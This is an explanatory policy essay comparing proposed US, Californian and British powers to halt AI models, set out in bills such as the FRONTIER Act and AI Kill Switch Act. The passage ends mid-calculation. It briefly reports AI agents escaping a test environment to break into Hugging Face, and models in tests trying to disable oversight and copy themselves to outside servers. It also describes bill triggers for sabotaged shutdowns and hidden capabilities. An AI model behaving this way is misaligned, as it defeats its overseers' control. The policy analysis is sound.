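# Pretextual use and permanent emergencies under standby AI halt powers

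## What a standby halt power is and how it can be misused

A standby halt power is a law, passed before any crisis, that lets a government order an AI developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. Congress has not enacted one, but several proposals were under consideration in the United States in December 2026. Officials could misuse such a power to target a firm they dislike, competitors could influence how it is used, and an order issued for a good reason could stay in force long after that reason has gone.

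An official uses the power by issuing an emergency order that names a developer or a model and states what must stop. The law must also specify a trigger, the facts that must exist before an order is lawful. A trigger can be an accident that has happened or a judgement that one is close. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.

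The effect of a halt order depends on what it stops. Halting training, the computation through which a model acquires its abilities, can prevent a dangerous capability from existing, but the official has to predict what the finished model would do. Halting release keeps a model from customers, though the developer's own staff and software agents may keep running it. An order can also target this internal use, which matters because the leading developers hold models stronger than any they sell. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt training, internal use and release. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers shutting down running systems but includes no power to stop training. Neither bill can do much about a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are already on other people's computers. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI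 security company Guardrail Technologies, pointed out in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no US order will reach.

### Why supporters want the power before a crisis

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had caused a security breach during a test of their hacking skills, as PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI's agents had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days after the announcement, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

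The break-in explains the bills' timing and the attention they received better than it explains their contents. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, and Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026), who introduced the FRONTIER Act, presented it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, which had circulated as a draft since June. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act also leaves unclear whether it would have covered the break-in. Its trigger excludes anything within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test. A defender of the bill could reply that it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents loose on another company's servers have left that environment.

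One argument for acting early is that a shutdown takes preparation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit, told Computer Weekly that no law now guarantees that developers can shut a system down when it malfunctions or slips out of human control. Developers have to build that ability, and officials have to know who decides, before a shutdown is needed. Legislation is also slow. The July bills were still in committee more than four months later. Congress can move faster after a shock, as it did when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, but haste leaves little time to debate safeguards.

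A legal argument for a standby power also appeals to some people who distrust the government with it. The argument is that a dedicated statute would limit officials as well as give them authority to act. Without one, officials who want to stop a model will use whatever older law seems to fit. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a serious problem that the government would rely on authorities not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the affected company, and urged Congress to legislate as soon as possible. In June 2026 the federal government had already moved against two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds without a halt statute.

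Even a justified halt does damage. Businesses that have built a model into their work lose it overnight, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised about the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer loses revenue and time while its rivals carry on, and defying the order could cost it up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. Because a halt does so much harm, the power to order one is valuable to anyone who can influence which developers are halted.

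### The proposals in December 2026

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the halt power to the Secretary of Commerce. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee; co-sponsor Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and the revised text had not appeared by the end of that month.
- The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor Ted Lieu wants it passed in the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress.
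- The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would go further and make developers get permits for advanced work from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. It has not become law.
- Anthropic's own draft bill would make the government prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model. The company has circulated it in Congress, and The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that it would rewrite a part overriding state laws.
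- California's plan, which Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November, would let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. It is a set of recommendations so far; Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
- In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. The bill it would amend was still before Parliament in July.

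The federal bills will lapse unless they become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If they lapse, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, and committees will start over. Versions of these bills will probably return, because Democrats take control of the House in January and Lieu joins their leadership as caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post there.

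### Pretext, capture and permanence

A pretext is a lawful reason that an official gives publicly to hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose government testers find that models from two developers, Alder and Birch, will both help a user build the same cyber weapon. Alder's chief executive has spent the spring attacking the administration. The Secretary halts Alder's model, citing the test, and leaves Birch's alone. Every statement in the order is true, and the flaw would justify a halt whoever was in office. The abuse is that the Secretary singled out Alder because of its chief executive's attacks. This is hard to prove because there are plausible innocent reasons to treat the companies differently. Alder may have ten times as many users, or may have refused a fix that Birch accepted.

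Regulatory capture occurs when private firms steer a public power to their own advantage. Suppose the Secretary has no quarrel with Alder. Birch's engineers, who know more about these models than anyone in the department, send over a careful file on the flaw in Alder's model and don't mention the one in their own. Or they help write the law's threshold, and it ends up just above the size of the model Birch is about to sell. The Secretary acts in good faith, on evidence that may be sound. The department can't simply refuse such help, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

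A permanent emergency is an emergency measure that officials renew so often that it works as ordinary, lasting law. Suppose Alder's model really did cause an accident, the Secretary halted it for 90 days, and Alder fixed the fault in the second month. To end the halt, an official has to declare in writing that the model is safe, and will be blamed for the next accident if that is wrong. Renewing without need harms Alder and customers who never find out what they missed. An official who puts the danger at one in a thousand may therefore still prefer to renew. The second renewal is easier than the first, because the memo already exists and because stopping would invite questions about why the last renewal was necessary. After eight renewals, the halt has lasted more than two years, and Alder's rivals have arranged their businesses around its absence.

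Nobody in that last story acts in bad faith, so looking for bad motives would not have helped Alder. A sunset, which ends an order on a fixed date unless someone acts to continue it, might have helped. So might rescission criteria, which are conditions stated in the order under which the official must withdraw it. But a sunset is almost useless against a pretext, because a week-long order can ruin a product launch or scare off an investor before it expires. Demanding better evidence of danger does not help much either when the flaw is real. In that case, Alder needs a way to find out how the government treated Birch, and why.

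With capture, the official may act in good faith and the halt may be short. Safeguards therefore have to address how information and drafting reach the official, through disclosure of who supplied the evidence and who proposed the threshold, and through testing by people with no stake in the result. The FRONTIER Act includes a similar safeguard for the private auditors it would license, who would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. Their independence matters because, according to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), an auditor who judges that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

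Real cases may well combine these problems. Birch's file could reach a Secretary who was already looking for a reason to punish Alder, and the order could then stay in force for years because nobody wants to sign the release. The safeguards also have drawbacks. A sunset clause can lift the halt on a dangerous model because an agency missed a deadline, and a duty to name sources can discourage a rival's employee from reporting a real danger.

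### Courts and inspectors general

Judicial review is a court's power to examine whether an official acted within the law, and to set the action aside if not. A judge hearing Alder's case would ask whether the statute authorised the order, whether the Secretary followed the required steps, and whether the Secretary adequately explained the order, but would not test the model again. Review usually comes after an order has taken effect, though a court can often suspend the order while the case proceeds.

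Congress can also postpone review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary basis for up to 45 days. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days, with renewals. Except for certain constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until a final one followed. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, Alder might never get a judge to review it, although it could ask for a hearing inside the department.

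US courts review most agency decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The FRONTIER Act would use the same test for final orders. The judge reads the record, meaning the material the agency had before it, and asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation that the record supports. The test is deferential, so judges can uphold an order even when they would have decided the other way. Alder would probably lose if it argued only that its flaw was not very serious. It would have a better chance arguing that the department treated the same flaw at Birch differently without explaining why, because courts do strike down unexplained inconsistency. But the record for an order against Alder may contain nothing about Birch, which would make it hard to get that comparison before the judge.

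An inspector general has a better chance of finding it. Inspectors general audit and investigate the US agency they work in, and report to both its head and Congress. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments each have one. Inspectors general can go through internal files and interview staff, so they may find the call from Birch, or the email about Alder's chief executive, that never entered the record. But they cannot cancel an order, and their findings may arrive long after the halt has done its damage. The AI Kill Switch Act gives them no specific task, though the department's inspector general could still investigate an order under general audit powers.

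## The case for halting first and reviewing afterwards

Courts and inspectors general usually review a halt after it has taken effect. Supporters of a strong halt power favor this order, arguing that an official with good reason to think a model is dangerous should be able to stop it the same day, and that whether the official was right can be disputed afterwards.

### Why supporters would act before a court does

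The argument for halting first is that a model can spread or do harm before a court can hold a hearing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection, common in data centres, can copy in under half an hour. Once thieves have the weights, or the developer has published them, no court order will get them back. A model can also do harm without being copied, by breaking into other computers. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, as saying that frontier systems would soon be able to run cyberattacks "at machine speed". Chaudhry added that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers.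 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) makes a similar case, citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Supporters also point out that an official who halts a safe model can lift the order, and the developer can resume training from the last saved copy, but nobody can undo the deaths from a catastrophe that a halt would have prevented. As a rough example, suppose that halting the model of Alder, the imaginary developer, for 45 days would cost Alder and its customers $500 million and would certainly prevent an accident. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of the accident, multiplied by the damage, is more than $500 million. That chance must be above 0.5% for a $100 billion catastrophe, and above 50% for an accident that only just reaches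 the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion. The argument is therefore very strong for the largest disasters and rather weak near the bottom of the bill's range, at least where the harm is to property.

Another worry is that a rich developer could quickly get an order blocked. The leading companies could have lawyers in court within hours, and a judge who has never seen the technical evidence might suspend the order until somebody explains it. If the danger is real, the model keeps running in the meantime. Some supporters therefore see it as a strength of the FRONTIER Act that its provisional orders are quick to issue and hard to overturn. An order that is likely to survive a challenge also gives a developer more reason to fix a fault when officials first raise it.

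Not everyone who backs a halt power goes this far. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Its supporters include ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US executive director, said the government must be able to shut AI systems down when they threaten national security. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made a commercial case, comparing shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. But the poll is about technical ability, and none of these supporters discusses how soon a court should be able to lift an order. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, answer that question in their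 bill in the way most favourable to the government.

### How an order would work under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill text lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional halt order on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, before the department has prepared a technical assessment of the model. That text is before the U.S. House of Representatives, and the sponsors are revising it.

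The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A defender would say that somebody has to decide, and that one official decides faster than two. But this allows the Secretary to issue an order against the advice of the department's own specialist, and section 8 does not require the Secretary to tell the developer or Congress when that has happened.

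Before issuing the order, the Secretary must normally warn Alder and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum period for this, so it might last a week or an afternoon. If the danger is too close to allow a warning, the Secretary can skip it but must explain why in a written statement that accompanies the order. This exception could be wide, because every provisional order already rests on a judgement that the risk is present or impending. A Secretary who would rather not give a warning will therefore usually have an argument for skipping it. Alder would still get an opportunity to fix the fault promptly afterwards.

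The order takes effect when the Secretary formally delivers it to Alder. It must identify the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, list the restrictions, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for rescission. If Alder could remove the danger by changing something, the order must describe the change, but the Secretary may halt a model even if no remedy exists. The restrictions can be quite narrow. The Secretary could cut off one group of users, close one channel of access, or allow a use only while a named safeguard is in place. The option of a narrow order helps the case for acting early because it leaves less damage to undo if the Secretary is wrong.

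Alder could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly different model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order covers modified versions of the halted model and later models that derive a substantial part of their training from it. It binds Alder's affiliates and successors, as well as anyone who knows about the order and joins Alder in the halted work. On top of the daily fines, a person who wilfully breaks the order, or gets somebody else to break it, faces up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General can obtain an injunction against a violation without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Alder could not defend itself in that proceeding by arguing that a final order was invalid.

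Alder can first contest the order at a hearing inside the department, which it must request within ten days of being served. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and may appoint a hearing officer to conduct it. Alder gets to see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, so it is hard to predict how demanding the hearing would be.

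The written finding for a final order must state its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the department must first apply them to Alder's case. If there are none, the final order needs no technical assessment. The Secretary can then renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, as long as a new finding about the current facts supports each renewal.

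Alder can also ask the Secretary to lift the order early. The Secretary must do so, in whole or in part, once Alder has met the rescission criteria or once lifting the order would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must answer within 14 days and give written reasons for any refusal. After a refusal, the Secretary may summarily reject further requests that are not based largely on new facts.

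### The first 45 days

A provisional order lapses 45 days after service at the latest. It lapses sooner if Alder asks for a hearing and gets an early decision, because the order then ends seven days after that decision. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding Alder's hearing or after Alder has let the ten days pass without asking for one. If everyone keeps to the deadlines, the choices look like this:

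| What Alder does | Latest day for the hearing decision | When the Secretary can issue a final order |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hearing on day 1 | Day 31 | Within seven days of the decision, so by day 38 |
| Asks for a hearing on day 10 | Day 40 | Within seven days of the decision, and by day 45 |
| Does not ask | None | From day 11 to day 45 |

Asking for a hearing can delay Alder's lawsuit, because most legal claims have to wait for a final order. If Alder skips the hearing, the Secretary could issue that order on day 11 and Alder could sue at once, whereas if it asks for a hearing on day 10, it may have to wait until day 45. But by skipping the hearing, Alder would give up an early look at the evidence, and the Secretary would have no duty to issue the order any sooner.

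If the Secretary instead lets the provisional order lapse, Alder could spend 45 days under a halt without any judge ever considering whether the Secretary misread the statute or had a reasonable basis for acting.

The bill does limit how often this can happen. The Secretary may not issue another provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. This stops an official from issuing one 45-day order after another on the same evidence. It would do little to stop an official who only wanted to spoil Alder's product launch, since one order would be enough.

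Once the Secretary has issued a final order, Alder can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction. The court must set a schedule within ten days and expedite the case, but the bill sets no deadline for a decision, so a slow case could outlast the first final order. The halt stays in force unless the judge suspends it. A full-length provisional order and a final order together last about 135 days before the Secretary needs to make a new finding.

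The speed of software is a good reason to let the Secretary act within hours, but a much weaker reason to bar judicial review for six weeks. Supporters need a separate argument for the bar, and the best is probably that testing takes time. On day three the department may have an alarming result that it can't yet fully explain. A judge who had to rule then would have to either take the department's word or release a model that nobody had finished testing. This concern is reasonable, but it supports deferring to the department in the early days more clearly than it supports a complete bar on review.

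Courts may not be the slowest part of the process. Licensed auditors have 72 hours to make a referral, and only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must retain one, probably about five companies. After the July break-in, Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models had caused it. Until then, an official relying on public reports would not have known which developer to name in an order. These delays weaken the claim that a halt cannot wait a day for a judge. A supporter of halting first could answer that a late warning leaves even less time to spare.

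### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not act on a forecast. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires a "covered incident", which means that one of four things has happened outside testing:

- A model, or someone else, has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model has done something its developer or operator did not intend, and has killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
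- A model has hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model has escaped control, by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Waiting for an incident is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can undo a catastrophe. The best reply is that three of these four types of incident require no injury or damage, so the Secretary could act after a small failure and before a large one. That reply is more convincing for models that visibly misbehave than for a model that obediently helps a customer build a weapon, because in that case the first clear sign of trouble may be the attack.

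Some of the bill's supporters describe a broader power than the text contains. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk in its instructions about the shutdown tools developers should build, but the power to issue orders depends on an incident. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also presents the bill as a solution to the problem that arose in June, when the Commerce Department used an export law against Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities. A dangerous ability is not in itself a covered incident, so the new power might not have been available in that case.

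The bill is stronger on preparation. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber defence agency, and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no comparable step. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident,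 which is far too long if the Secretary is supposed to stop something that spreads in hours.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The order stays in force during the review. The Secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal, so the review ends within a week of the order. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and nothing in the text requires it to wait for the Secretary's answer. In this respect the AI Kill Switch Act is more favorable to developers than the FRONTIER Act, which would initially bar court review.

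The bill is much less favorable to Alder later on. It sets no end date for an order, requires no criteria for lifting one, and has no renewal process that would make the Secretary review the facts again. If Alder fixed its fault on day 70, the 60-day period for going to court would have passed, and the Secretary would not have to answer a request to lift the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, each renewal counts as a new final order that Alder can challenge.

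### California and Britain

California's recommendations stem from an executive order Governor Newsom signed in September. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the governor, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models, and the state's emergency orders would be immediate. That leaves little time for a court hearing beforehand, so review would ordinarily come afterwards, as under the federal bills.

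The plan pairs this power with more routine oversight. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Officials might then know a good deal about a model before an emergency began, which would help with the problem of late information. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected the "kill switch" part of the report to be silly but was pleasantly surprised by its advice on emergency powers, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Bullock also noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent testers. The governor's office chose which reactions to publish, so they show what supporters like about the plan but are weak evidence of how many people agree.

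A halt power also needs people who know how to use it. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk officers, argues that authorising a shutdown is easier than settling what evidence should trigger one and who may act on it, and making sure that someone has tested the procedure.

The FRONTIER Act could complicate California's plan. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it does not list emergency shutdowns. California might therefore keep its power to halt a model but lose much of the testing and reporting it would use to decide when to do so.

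In Britain, the amendment Alex Sobel backed would add a last-resort power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Because the amendment covers data centres as well as models, it could apply to a copy of an open model running on British computers no matter who developed it, which the American bills mostly can't do.

### What supporters concede and which checks they rely on

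Officials who act on preliminary evidence will sometimes halt a safe model. Supporters of halting first consider this acceptable because the government can lift the order. But lifting an order does not give a developer back its lost months or customers, and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act offers no compensation. Compensating developers for wrongful halts would make the claim that halts are reversible more convincing, although it might also make a cautious Secretary slower to act.

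The sponsors clearly expect mistakes and possible abuse, since they wrote checks into the bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the expiry dates, the fresh finding for each renewal, the duty to lift an order once its conditions are met, the Secretary's burden of proof at the hearing, and reports to Congress. These checks do constrain a Secretary who has made an honest mistake, who will read Alder's evidence, see that the fault is fixed and lift the order.

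They offer less protection against a Secretary acting in bad faith, because most of them depend on the Secretary, who makes the preliminary determination, appoints the hearing officer and rules on requests for rescission. Congress is the main outside check during the provisional order. Four committees, two in each chamber, must receive a copy of the order within three days, along with its preliminary basis and any explanation for skipping the warning. They can demand answers in public and ask for evidence that the file on Alder may leave out, such as a test showing the same flaw in its rival Birch's model. Congress would have to pass a law to lift the order itself. How hard the committees press may depend on who chairs them. Democrats will run the two House committees from January, so a Secretary in the present administration could expect hostile questions from at least those.

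## The case for requiring a judge's approval before a halt

Congress could question the Secretary only after Alder's model had stopped. Some people want to require the government to persuade a court that a model is dangerous before stopping it. The best-known version of this proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that became public in October 2026.

### What a judge could do beforehand

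A judge who hears the case before a halt takes effect can prevent losses that a later ruling could not undo. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said "it should be guarded against abuse", in a statement reprinted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino thought it made sense for courts to apply "a meaningful standard".

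Going to court first also makes it harder to use a pretext. The Secretary would have to describe the danger in writing, attach evidence and send a lawyer to answer questions before Alder's model stopped. That would make it harder to order the halt first and pick the most defensible reason later. A refusal would be embarrassing, so an official with a weak case might never file it.

Requiring a judge's approval also weakens threats. An official who can halt a model with a signature can ask a developer for favours in return for not signing, and no court will hear about it. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposes Anthropic's draft, still takes this kind of abuse seriously. If the official needed a judge's approval, Alder's lawyers could estimate the government's chances and refuse the demand when the evidence was poor.

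This works less well when the flaw is real and Birch's model shares it. A judge who considers only whether Alder's model is dangerous will correctly conclude that it is. The comparison with Birch would matter only if the law made unequal treatment a reason to refuse approval.

Officials could also avoid the judge by using a different law. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's other national security authorities or its export controls. That was meant to reassure people who thought the new power too weak, but it also limits how well the draft can prevent pretextual use. The Commerce Department did not need a judge's approval when it used export law against Anthropic's models in June.

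### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed giving governments legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". But the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. That objection was among the disagreements that held up an AI bill three senators had nearly agreed on, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, which relayed reporting by Punchbowl.

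Politico published the company's confidential draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its trigger as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, so the bills differ more in who decides whether to order a halt.

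Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to approve a halt. The judge would sit in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition the court with its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.

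A judge deciding without deference would have to determine whether the model really is that dangerous, whereas under the arbitrary-and-capricious test a judge asks only whether the department reasoned acceptably. This would protect Alder much better against a weak case, but the decision would be very hard for a judge who may never have read a model evaluation.

Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but the published accounts of the draft mention no deadline for a ruling. The model could stay in use until the judge ruled. The department might also start late, because evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, and the department would then need time to prepare its case.

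Anthropic's draft would still give the government more power than OpenAI proposed in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluate the most capable models before release and suggest fixes, but "not ... approve or block deployments". If the office missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

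### The ARI blueprint and Amodei's outline

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that Brad Carson leads, also gives courts a central role, but the detailed plan in its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* lets officials order a halt without first getting a court's approval. A senior official in an office named by the statute, advised by technical staff, could issue an order that took effect immediately. The order could cover development, internal use or release, and could require a specific fix or the recall of a model. The paper's summary sounds more like prior approval, because it describes the government taking action "through the courts" to stop dangerous work.

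The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but it would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". In US administrative law, substantial evidence usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which can be less than proof that it is more likely than not. If the court upheld the order, Alder could appeal in the normal way.

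When a court is slow, the public loses under Anthropic's draft because a dangerous model keeps running. Under ARI's plan, Alder loses at first, and the government loses if the delay goes on too long.

ARI expects officials to need this power rarely, because developers' own safety frameworks would have to state when work must stop. But the plan also calls for a halt whenever there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate. That halt would last until the dispute was resolved, with no 72-hour limit. An official who wanted to avoid a judge might therefore dispute a safeguard instead of declaring an emergency.

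On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described another arrangement. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, one of which covers testing and auditing. As quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wrote that the government should be able to block commercial releases, internal use and frontier training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wanted these decisions to go through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

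That passage does not require a judge or set a deadline. An administrative process normally happens inside an agency, so the wording fits the FRONTIER Act's hearings at least as well as Anthropic's October draft, though it could also describe a process that ends with a petition to a court. The required showing is also looser, since an unacceptable risk need not be imminent. The power would extend to training, whereas Politico described the October draft as covering release and use. This outline is not enough evidence to count Amodei as a supporter of prior court approval.

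Amodei rejects a general pause, so the power would apply case by case. That is not enough for some critics, such as Eli Lifland (2026), who wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Neither a judge nor an agency could deliver that by examining one model at a time.

### Too slow and too weak

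Many safety advocates strongly disliked Anthropic's draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said it made him "viscerally angry". Some critics also said the draft put the company's interests first.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that the government should take down a frontier model that looks dangerous first and argue afterwards. Cimino had compared the draft to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that those hazards do ordinary amounts of damage, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Hashim quotes a related worry from LawAI's Charlie Bullock, who expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" because they would not need a licence.

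Calvin objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A federal judge would normally consider both in an ordinary dispute over an injunction. A defender could reply that the trigger already accounts for the second harm, since the judge must find a risk of catastrophe before issuing any order. That is a reasonable answer, but a judge could still find such a risk and refuse the order because it would harm the developer too much.

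The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. Cimino promised to revise the language on state law. In his November essay, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

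Cimino also conceded that too high a bar would leave the power unused when the government needed it. This suggests that Anthropic is more committed to having a judge than to this draft's standard of proof. A law can require a judge's approval without adopting that standard. Police usually need a judge's approval to search a house, but they only have to show probable cause, and the judge normally hears only their side. Congress could write a halt law the same way.

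### How quickly a court can act

In an emergency, US courts can already issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes within hours. The order makes someone stop doing something until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant one without telling the other side if the applicant provides a sworn statement of specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm would come before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also explain any efforts to notify the other side and why the judge should not wait for them. An order granted this way lasts up to 14 days, though the judge can extend it for good cause, and the other side can ask the judge to lift it after giving two days' notice.

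Workplace safety law gives a precedent. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal court to restrain an imminent danger. The judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, and that order can last up to five days. Mowshowitz regards this procedure as halting first "with a fig leaf", and he has a point, because the employer may learn of the case only when the order arrives. But by then a judge has read a sworn statement, and an official who invents facts in it risks prosecution.

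A halt law could work the same way. Commerce would file sworn evidence in the morning, a judge could order the model stopped by evening, and Alder would get a full hearing within two weeks. If the department has its evidence ready, this answers much of the objection that court approval is too slow. A judge could not act in time to stop an attack that finishes in minutes, but a Secretary acting alone probably couldn't either.

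For a judge to rule this quickly, the law would have to accept a weaker showing at first. In an afternoon, a judge could decide whether the sworn evidence was serious enough to justify a two-week stop, but could not independently determine whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of prior approval would then have to accept that Alder might be halted for those two weeks without having had a chance to oppose it.

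### An illustrative calculation

Whether a judge's approval is worth waiting for depends on how often officials are wrong and how much harm the delay allows. Let *q* be the share of requested halts that are justified, *d* the number of days a judge adds, and *H* the expected harm from each day's delay to a justified halt. Let *s* be the share of unjustified requests that a judge stops, and *W* the cost of one unjustified halt. Averaged over all requests, delay costs *qdH*, and the judge saves (1 − *q*)*sW*. Prior approval pays when:

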